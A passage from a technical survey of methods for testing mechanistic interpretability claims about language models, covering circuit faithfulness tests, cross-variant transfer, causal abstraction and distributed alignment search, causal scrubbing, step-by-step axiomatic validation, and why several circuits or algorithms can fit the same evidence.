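Passing the test means only that the circuit is better than most random circuits of the kind it was compared with, so the difficulty of the test depends heavily on the size of those random circuits. Beating random circuits of the same size is easy. Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits still beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat those with 90%.

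The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a very large random circuit will usually lack something important. A random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9 would contain all of a given set of 20 edges only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and all of a set of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing how often a random circuit matches the proposed circuit's faithfulness with how often it contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit is exactly what the task requires, the two probabilities should be about equal. The induction circuit came closer to this than the docstring circuit, although their sufficiency results looked similar.

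The partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the candidate circuit with the damage from knocking out random circuits. Damage is the distance between the remaining model's scores and the full model's. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were the same size as the candidate and came from outside it. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

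Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

Knocking out only the circuit can do more damage than replacing every activation in the model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 between "Mary" and "John". Replacing every activation with its value on a prompt about three other people is equivalent to running the model on that prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears there, so the logit difference is about 0 and the damage is 3.5. When only the circuit is knocked out, the other components still process the original names. If those components make "John" more likely than "Mary", the logit difference could fall to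 −1, for a damage of 4.5.

A knockout can therefore cause large damage because the original and replaced activations conflict, so the damage does not reliably measure how much of the task the circuit performs. Shi and colleagues also conclude that this measure is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

### Transfer to other versions of the task

All of these tests use one set of prompts per task, usually written from a few templates. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list) and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and must name the object in one of them. Each comparison uses two variants that differ in only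 one respect, such as the number of people, the word order or the use of letters instead of names.

For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from the other variant. If Cᵢ is the circuit from variant i and Dⱼ are the test prompts of variant j, the shortfall is

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

the faithfulness of variant j's own circuit minus that of the transferred one. Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, they drew two random resamples of the test prompts, noted how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that 95% of the repeats did not exceed, typically about 0.06.

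The table counts 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit found on one variant of a task can do much worse on another. In Qwen, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item on a list has a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, while the circuit found for eighth-item questions reaches 0.93 on them. Anyone who studied only first-item questions would be wrong to claim they had found "the entity-binding circuit".

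Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. Three of these pairs compare IOI with names to IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y", each in a different model.

| Model | Letter prompts: own circuit | Letter prompts: name circuit | Name prompts: own circuit | Name prompts: letter circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
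| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The result holds in all three models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the transferred circuits recover between 56% and 79% of the behaviour, which suggests that the mechanisms share many parts. Circuits from unrelated tasks often do far worse. In Llama, for example, the addition circuit scores −0.17 on entity binding.

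The other two-way failures are less convincing. In one, Qwen's circuit for the eighth item has a faithfulness of 0.96 on questions about the third item, while the circuit found on those questions scores 1.08. The transferred circuit is closer to the full model, but the transfer counts as a failure because 0.96 is lower than 1.08. If circuits were compared by their distance from 1, this pair would count as a one-way transfer.

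The noise floor also covers only the choice of test prompts, but the choice of discovery prompts matters too. When Rai and colleagues found two circuits on separate halves of the same variant's data, the circuits shared only about 73% of their edges. Pairs with one-way transfer typically shared almost as many, about 71%, so some of the 86 one-way results may reflect unstable discovery. Repeating the transfer test between two circuits for the same variant would show how many.

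Faithfulness also cannot show whether a circuit combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG in Llama on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The resulting circuit was at least as faithful on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, scoring 0.92 on addition (against 0.92) and 0.70 on entity binding (against 0.60). About 15% of the combined circuit's edges appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. The pattern held for all ten combinations of task pair and model with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine with plain EAP. A circuit for a single task could also combine mechanisms unnoticed if the model handles some of the task's prompts differently.

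The proposed remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. The method scores every edge on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores, and runs ordinary circuit discovery on each group. For the seven two-way failures, it mostly put the two variants into different groups, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than a random split. The method is a reasonable way to find candidates for a transfer test, but the groups are not evidence of separate mechanisms.

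### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

A circuit that works on every version of a task may still not be specific to that task, because it could consist of components that the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits.

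They measure consistency as the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, the share is 90%. To test necessity, they compare the model's accuracy after zeroing the task's circuit with its accuracy after zeroing a random set of components outside the circuit. The random set has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. This control is important because removing that many components would reduce accuracy on almost any task.

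The specificity gap is the difference between the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit and the average accuracy lost by ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. Every experiment was run twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
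| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent, and for most tasks they pass the necessity test. But ablating another task's circuit does almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient method, found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

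In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

Zeroing several MLP layers could break the model, which would make ablating any two circuits look equally harmful. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment using mean activations over the task's counterfactual prompts, which should preserve more of the model's general functions. The gap rose only to 1.6 points, so damage to the model does not seem to explain most of the result. Using activations from each prompt's own counterfactual would be a stricter check, because it removes little besides the information the task depends on.

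These results also weaken the common argument that overlap between two tasks' circuits is a sign that the tasks use the same algorithm. For example, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found in 2024 that in GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also belong to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani point out that the shared parts may be ones that every task needs. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to ablate the shared heads and check whether performance on unrelated tasks also drops.

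Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The 10% cut-off may cause part of this inconsistency, because it puts more than 20,000 neurons into each prompt's circuit, many of which may be irrelevant. However, neurons were far less consistent than whole components at every cut-off from 1% to 30%. The roughly one thousand neurons that do recur seem important for most tasks, but not for IOI, where ablating them left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

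Of the six tasks Li and Subramani tested, only addition had a circuit of whole components with a part clearly specific to the task. They took the components that appeared in every addition prompt's circuit but not in the corresponding circuit for another task. Ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the components selected in the same way harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

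## Testing a claim about the algorithm a model runs

A circuit can pass every test described so far without anyone knowing what its parts compute. Two researchers might agree on which components of a model add two numbers but disagree about the algorithm, meaning which intermediate quantities the model computes, where it stores them and how it uses them. One might think that the model carries digits from one column to the next, and the other that it has memorised patterns for different ranges of numbers.

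Researchers test claims about the algorithm a model runs in three main ways. In causal abstraction, they change an intermediate quantity and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they swap activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true and check whether performance stays about the same. In the axiomatic approach, they compare the model with the algorithm step by step.

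### Changing an intermediate quantity

In causal abstraction, researchers first write the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the four digits as inputs and one intermediate variable, the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits sum to at least 10. The tens part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry, and the last digit depends only on the ones digits.

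The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which gives 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer changes to 32. We then make the same change in the language model by copying the features that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the model now answers 32, the pair counts as a match when we compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

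This pair also distinguishes the carry from other information the features might hold. If they held the whole answer, the model would output 77. If they held the tens part of the answer, it would output 72, and if they held nothing relevant, it would still output 42.

The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter than this test. Let τ be a function that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if

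τ(N_I(x)) = A_τ(I)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention I. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same values as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. IIA covers only a sample of interventions and compares only the final outputs. An algorithm with an invented intermediate step could therefore reach 100% if that step never affects the output.

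### Finding where the model stores a variable

Early users of causal abstraction had to guess which part of a network held each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong guess could miss causal structure that was really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes "a and b". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

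h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs.

If we guess that h₁ holds a and h₂ holds b, two of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output. The guess is wrong even though its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 94%.

The network does represent a and b separately, along axes rotated 20 degrees from those of the units. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal a and b exactly. Swapping these coordinates instead of the units gives the predicted answer every time.

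Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer and token position, and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation vector at that place.
3. Run the model on a base prompt and a counterfactual, rotate both vectors, copy the variable's coordinates from the counterfactual to the base, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output under the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

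Coordinates that don't belong to any variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as space for activity that does not affect the behaviour. The original method required a manual search to choose the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. DAS found a subspace for each intermediate comparison, with an IIA of 100%.

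Geiger and colleagues also got 100% IIA on a language task, but the score was misleading. A fine-tuned language model read two sentences that differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and judged whether the first sentence implied the second. The proposed variable was whether one word entails the other. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like this variable, but they could split the subspace into separate representations of the two words. The model had apparently stored the words without yet working out how they were related. Swapping both words has the same effect on the output as swapping the relation between them, so IIA is the same under both accounts. No such split was possible in the network that compares pairs, so there is much better evidence that this network computes the comparisons themselves.

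### Choosing counterfactuals that separate rival variables

We can distinguish rival accounts only by using pairs of prompts for which they predict different answers. In MIB's multiple-choice task, a question might offer A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown, where D is correct. Mueller and colleagues' algorithm first finds the position of the correct option (fourth), then looks up its letter. A set of features might encode either the position or the letter. The table shows the answer each possibility predicts when we copy those features from three different counterfactual prompts. Counterfactuals that change the letters use Q, R, S and T.

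| Change in the counterfactual | Its own right answer | Prediction if the features hold the position | Prediction if they hold the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown moves to first place | A | A | A |
| New letters | T | D | T |
| Both | Q | A | Q |

A test that only reordered the options would give both accounts the same score. Mueller and colleagues therefore use all three kinds of counterfactual.

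The carry data separate the rival explanations less well. Half of the pairs are random, and the other half change the carry while keeping much of the rest fixed, as in the base 17 + 75 and the counterfactual 11 + 71. Setting the carry to 0 should change the answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71. Features that held the whole answer would therefore pass the test on this pair too, and only the random pairs could distinguish them from features that held just the carry.

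### The causal-variable track of MIB

MIB's second track turns this test into a benchmark. It fixes the algorithm and the prompts, then compares how well different methods find the features that match each variable. DAS learns its own features. The other methods start from a fixed set of features and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. These features can be raw neurons (single dimensions of the activation vector), principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The simplest baseline swaps the full activation vector.

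The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The position results come from the easy science questions. The country results come from RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. The aim in RAVEL is to change one attribute without changing the others.

| Method | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Country, Llama |
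|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Mask on principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Mask on SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Full vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the best layer average for every variable in the track except the carry in Gemma, partly because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to build its features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as a target for the other methods.

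SAE features had a lower layer average than raw neurons in all 16 comparisons, although the gap was small on RAVEL. This result applies to two public collections of SAEs and these particular variables. SAE features may still be useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of yet.

The evidence for the answer position is good. On the simpler multiple-choice task, DAS reaches 91% to 100% accuracy in the best layer, depending on the model. The answer letter is an easier case. Swapping the full vector changes the letter with 99% to 100% accuracy in the best layer, because at some point the vector at the end of the prompt determines the answer.

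The carry scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. An intervention that did nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs, where the carry is the same, and on none of the structured pairs, for an average of about 25%. Copying the whole answer could score close to 50% if the structured pairs all resemble the published example. DAS's 35% in Gemma is poor by comparison, and Mueller and colleagues put the Gemma results at chance level. Its 65% in Llama is higher than either shortcut would explain, but they see "only faint signs of success" there. The country scores also need a baseline, because half of the RAVEL prompts ask about a different attribute, so doing nothing would score about 50%.

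For IOI, the track tests a more detailed account of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its identity and its position, and that both contribute roughly linearly to the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues fitted a linear model with one variable for each signal and measured how well each method could change the signals separately. DAS did best, with mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. The signals can be partly separated, but an error of 2.08 means predictions are typically off by about 1.4 logits, while the average logit difference on the task is about 3.5.

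All of these results cover only prompts that the model answers correctly, so they don't show how it computes the sums it gets wrong.

### Whether a low score counts against the method or the algorithm

An IIA of 35% means that DAS did not find features that behave like a carry, but it does not establish whether such features exist. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear way that a rotation cannot isolate. The search also covered only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so it could have missed a carry variable stored at another token. Gemma splits numbers into digits, which probably explains some of the difference between its scores and Llama's.

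There is some evidence that the DAS search fell short in Gemma. A mask on raw neurons reached 43% in the best layer, compared with 35% for DAS. A set of neurons spans a subspace, so DAS could have found one at least as good if it had enough dimensions. Its score is a lower bound on how well the best alignment would do, and here that bound is too low.

Two further experiments would make a low score more informative. The first is to train a network to use a carry, with interchange intervention training, and run the same search on it. If DAS found the carry there, its failure to find one in Gemma would be stronger evidence against the algorithm. The second is to test a rival account of addition in the same model with the same method. An IIA of 90% for the rival would be much stronger evidence against the carry than the carry's 35% alone.

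The 2025 shared task partly tested the idea that DAS is too simple. Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team in this track, entered two extensions of DAS. One uses a function to squash each feature value to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues report that, on RAVEL in Llama, both raised the layer average over the three attributes from 65% to 75%. Gains on the multiple-choice task were at most four points.

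The squashing version scored 65% on the carry in Llama's best layer, the same as plain DAS, and the team submitted no result for the other version. This doesn't support the idea that Llama stores the carry non-linearly, but it rules out very little, since other non-linear methods might succeed. Arad and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so high scores from such methods need their own controls.

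### Causal scrubbing: swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention is usually meant to change the model's answer in a predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that makes as many swaps as possible at once, using only those that should leave the behaviour intact if the claim is true.

Suppose a model reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The test then works as follows:

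1. Pick a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and start at the output.
2. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, pick a random input on which it should have the same value. For A, this could be (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3. For B it could not, since 0 is not.
3. For components that do not matter, such as C, use the activation from any random input.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each component, back to the start of the network. Only the first number matters to A, for example, so the rest of what A receives can come from yet another input.
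5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with the original model's.

Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is its loss with the correct answers shuffled.

They applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. When they added a claim about where the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88%. It recovered 84% with a claim about the third head's information instead, and 72% with all the claims together.

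The most detailed hypothesis got the lowest score because it allows the most swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run. It also explains more than the others, so it isn't necessarily a worse description. This makes scores hard to compare between hypotheses that differ in detail.

The same problem affects their second result. In a two-layer model, they tested a simple account of induction, which recovered only 35% of the performance. Revising the account, for instance by letting the relevant head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%. The low first score was a useful warning that the standard account leaves a lot out. But the revisions also let information flow through more paths, leaving fewer activations to swap, so part of the improvement may come from testing a weaker claim.

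Even a hypothesis with no content passes this test perfectly. If the hypothesis is that every component holds the complete input, then no two different inputs are interchangeable, so the test makes no swaps. This hypothesis would fail under causal abstraction, which also makes swaps that should change the answer.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. Suppose A feeds into B and C, B also feeds into C, and the output depends on B and C. After an ordinary interchange intervention on B and C, the output depends on only two inputs. But A reaches the output by three paths, and causal scrubbing can use a different input for each. It can therefore reject some hypotheses that would pass interchange interventions on the original network, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

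### How a false hypothesis can pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. The method gave sensible results on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Among 24 hypotheses about the order, the loss was zero for those equivalent to the true one and generally increased with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis.

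Yet a completely false hypothesis can also score 100%. Take a model that reads two bits and should say whether they differ, but simply outputs the first bit. It is wrong on half of the inputs:

| Input | Right answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs the second bit, when it actually outputs the first. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, which makes the output random. The random output is wrong half the time, just as the original output was, so the average loss doesn't change and the hypothesis passes.

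Errors cancel out in this example because the scrubbed model does better on some inputs and worse on others. This is more likely when the model performs badly to begin with, but the model need not be useless. In a second example, a model sums several numbers, and its answer is always 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the model ignores it. Scrubbing reduces the error to 0 on a quarter of the inputs, raises it to 4 on another quarter and leaves it at 2 on the rest, so the average error is still 2.

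Looking at the loss on each input would expose both errors. However, one commenter on the post defends averages, arguing that a model may contain random interference that doesn't affect its overall performance, and that a good explanation shouldn't be penalized for leaving it out. This is reasonable if the claim is only about why the model does well on average, but a claim about how the model arrives at each answer requires an input-by-input comparison.

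Redwood Research describes other ways a flawed hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, like the Negative Name Movers in IOI. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add the details to the hypothesis that change the result most. If the score drops sharply, the original hypothesis left out something important.

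The method did not become standard. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, said in a later comment that this was partly because it takes effort to implement and partly because it makes people's explanations look bad. Shlegeris considers the negative results the main contribution and says they led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. However, another commenter reports that an explanation of a small model that does modular addition held up well under the test.

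### Checking each step of the algorithm

Both methods test the hypothesis against the model's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also compares intermediate values. Its method divides the model and the proposed program into the same number of steps and defines two translations for each step. Abstraction (α) turns activations into the program's values, and concretisation (γ) turns those values back into activations.

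Let mᵢ(x) be the model's activations after step i, Pᵢ(x) the program's value after step i, pᵢ the program's step i by itself, Rᵢ the rest of the model after step i, and M(x) the model's answer. Each of the following axioms must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε for a random input x, at every step:

1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(mᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(x). The model's activations translate into the value that the program has reached.
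2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(mᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(mᵢ₋₁(x))). The program's step gives the right result when it starts from the model's own previous value.
3. Prefix replaceability: M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(x))). Replacing everything up to step i with the program leaves the answer unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(mᵢ₋₁(x))))). Replacing only step i leaves the answer unchanged.

The second and fourth axioms check each step separately, while the first and third check whether errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 50%.

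Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. The model reads a formula of ten clauses, each requiring at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". It must decide whether any assignment of true and false to the five variables satisfies all ten clauses. It is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

They concluded from attention patterns and neuron activations that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They proposed two accounts of what makes a neuron active. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The complex account uses a decision tree for each neuron, so some assignments can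 reduce the neuron's activity.

The table shows ε, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of formulas that violate each axiom.

| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evaluation, simple account | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Evaluation, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

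The simple account predicts the neurons' activity much less accurately, but replacing the model's steps with it changes the answer less often. It would therefore have scored better on a test of outputs alone, which is the best argument for also checking intermediate values.

A formula counts as a violation if the interpretation is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons, so an error rate of 18% would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron if errors were independent. There is no fixed limit for ε, so saying that an interpretation "satisfies the axioms" means little without the value of ε.

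The results also depend on the translations. The parsing step matches perfectly only if "x₀ or x₁" counts as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". If the order must match, ε rises to 0.849. Ignoring the order is justified because the second layer hardly responds to it. It is harder to justify having γ set each active neuron to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5 at which α counts it as active. Without this boost, replacing the evaluation step changes the answer for about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the simple account. The low replaceability errors therefore depend partly on giving the model stronger activations than the threshold requires.

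Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published account of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The account matched the model perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but it was wrong on every input when they rounded the values of the second step to one decimal place. The account may well describe how the model reaches its answers, but it does not give the model's exact intermediate values.

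The axioms can also accept a program that uses an intermediate value the model ignores, an error that an interchange intervention can detect. Suppose a model computes a carry but then works out the tens part again from the digits. A program that uses the carry could still satisfy all four axioms, because they use each input's own values, and on ordinary sums the carry always agrees with the digits. An interchange intervention can set the carry to 0 on 17 + 25, so that it contradicts the digits. The model would still answer 42, whereas the program would answer 32.

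## Ruling out other explanations of the same evidence

An intervention can change a model's answer exactly as a false claim predicts, because a different mechanism could produce the same change. Suppose that patching one S-Inhibition Head lowers the logit difference by 1 on average. This effect is the experiment's estimand, the exact quantity it measures, and it is well defined once we have fixed the head, the prompts and the replacement values. The claim that the head stores the repeated name follows from this effect only under extra conditions, called identification assumptions. One such assumption is that the patch acts through a route the model normally uses.

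More data does not help in that case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny model. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input bit, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either node alone is perfectly faithful when the other is set to 0, like the identical sub-circuits C₁ and C₂ in the completeness example. The circuit with both nodes is also perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

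A different intervention distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Extra interventions can only reduce the number of candidates that fit perfectly. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

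### Several circuits or algorithms fit equally well

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found 45,543 ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, or about 536 per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could implement each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with an IIA of 100%, in 159 different ways in total.

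These counts overstate the number of real rivals. The full network is one of the 85 circuits and contains all the others. Some of the gate interpretations are also compatible with each other. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is the number of them that are 1. It is an OR gate with a cut-off at 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off at 1.5, but "this neuron counts its inputs" accounts for both. The result for the two algorithms, which both passed the standard test perfectly, is harder to explain away.

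The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, so models that use the same components for many tasks may be less ambiguous than these networks. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones was also ambiguous. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with all the earlier layers.

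Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations can be equally good for predicting or controlling a model, but the ambiguity is a serious problem for the claim that the model runs one algorithm and not another.

Different circuits can also perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The paper drew tokens from four bands based on how often they appear in the training data, plus a control sample from the full range, and ran ACDC three times for each band and model. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone don't show that the models copy rare tokens in a different way.

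The transfer tests suggest otherwise. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one band also helped on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. ACDC seems to pick one of many sets of edges that work, and token frequency affects which one it picks.

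Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. The same paper therefore includes small transformers trained to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

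"One mechanism" is a slightly stronger conclusion than transfer alone supports. Two parallel copies of the same computation would transfer perfectly, but Méloux and colleagues would count them as two explanations because the algorithm is in two places. The shared core and the interchange interventions, which showed that activations from different frequency bands are interchangeable, are better evidence for a single mechanism.

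Source-level evaluation can hide these differences between circuits. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so it treats two circuits as identical if their edges start at the same 20 heads. It raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A claim about particular connections should also rest on edges that appear in most of several runs.

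### A patch can open a dormant pathway

Patching a direction in activation space can also change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output.

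Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5. Replacing h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now leave h₃ alone and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. If h′ is the counterfactual activation, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has turned a difference in h₁, which the network ignores, into a change in h₂, which it never otherwise uses. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries x.

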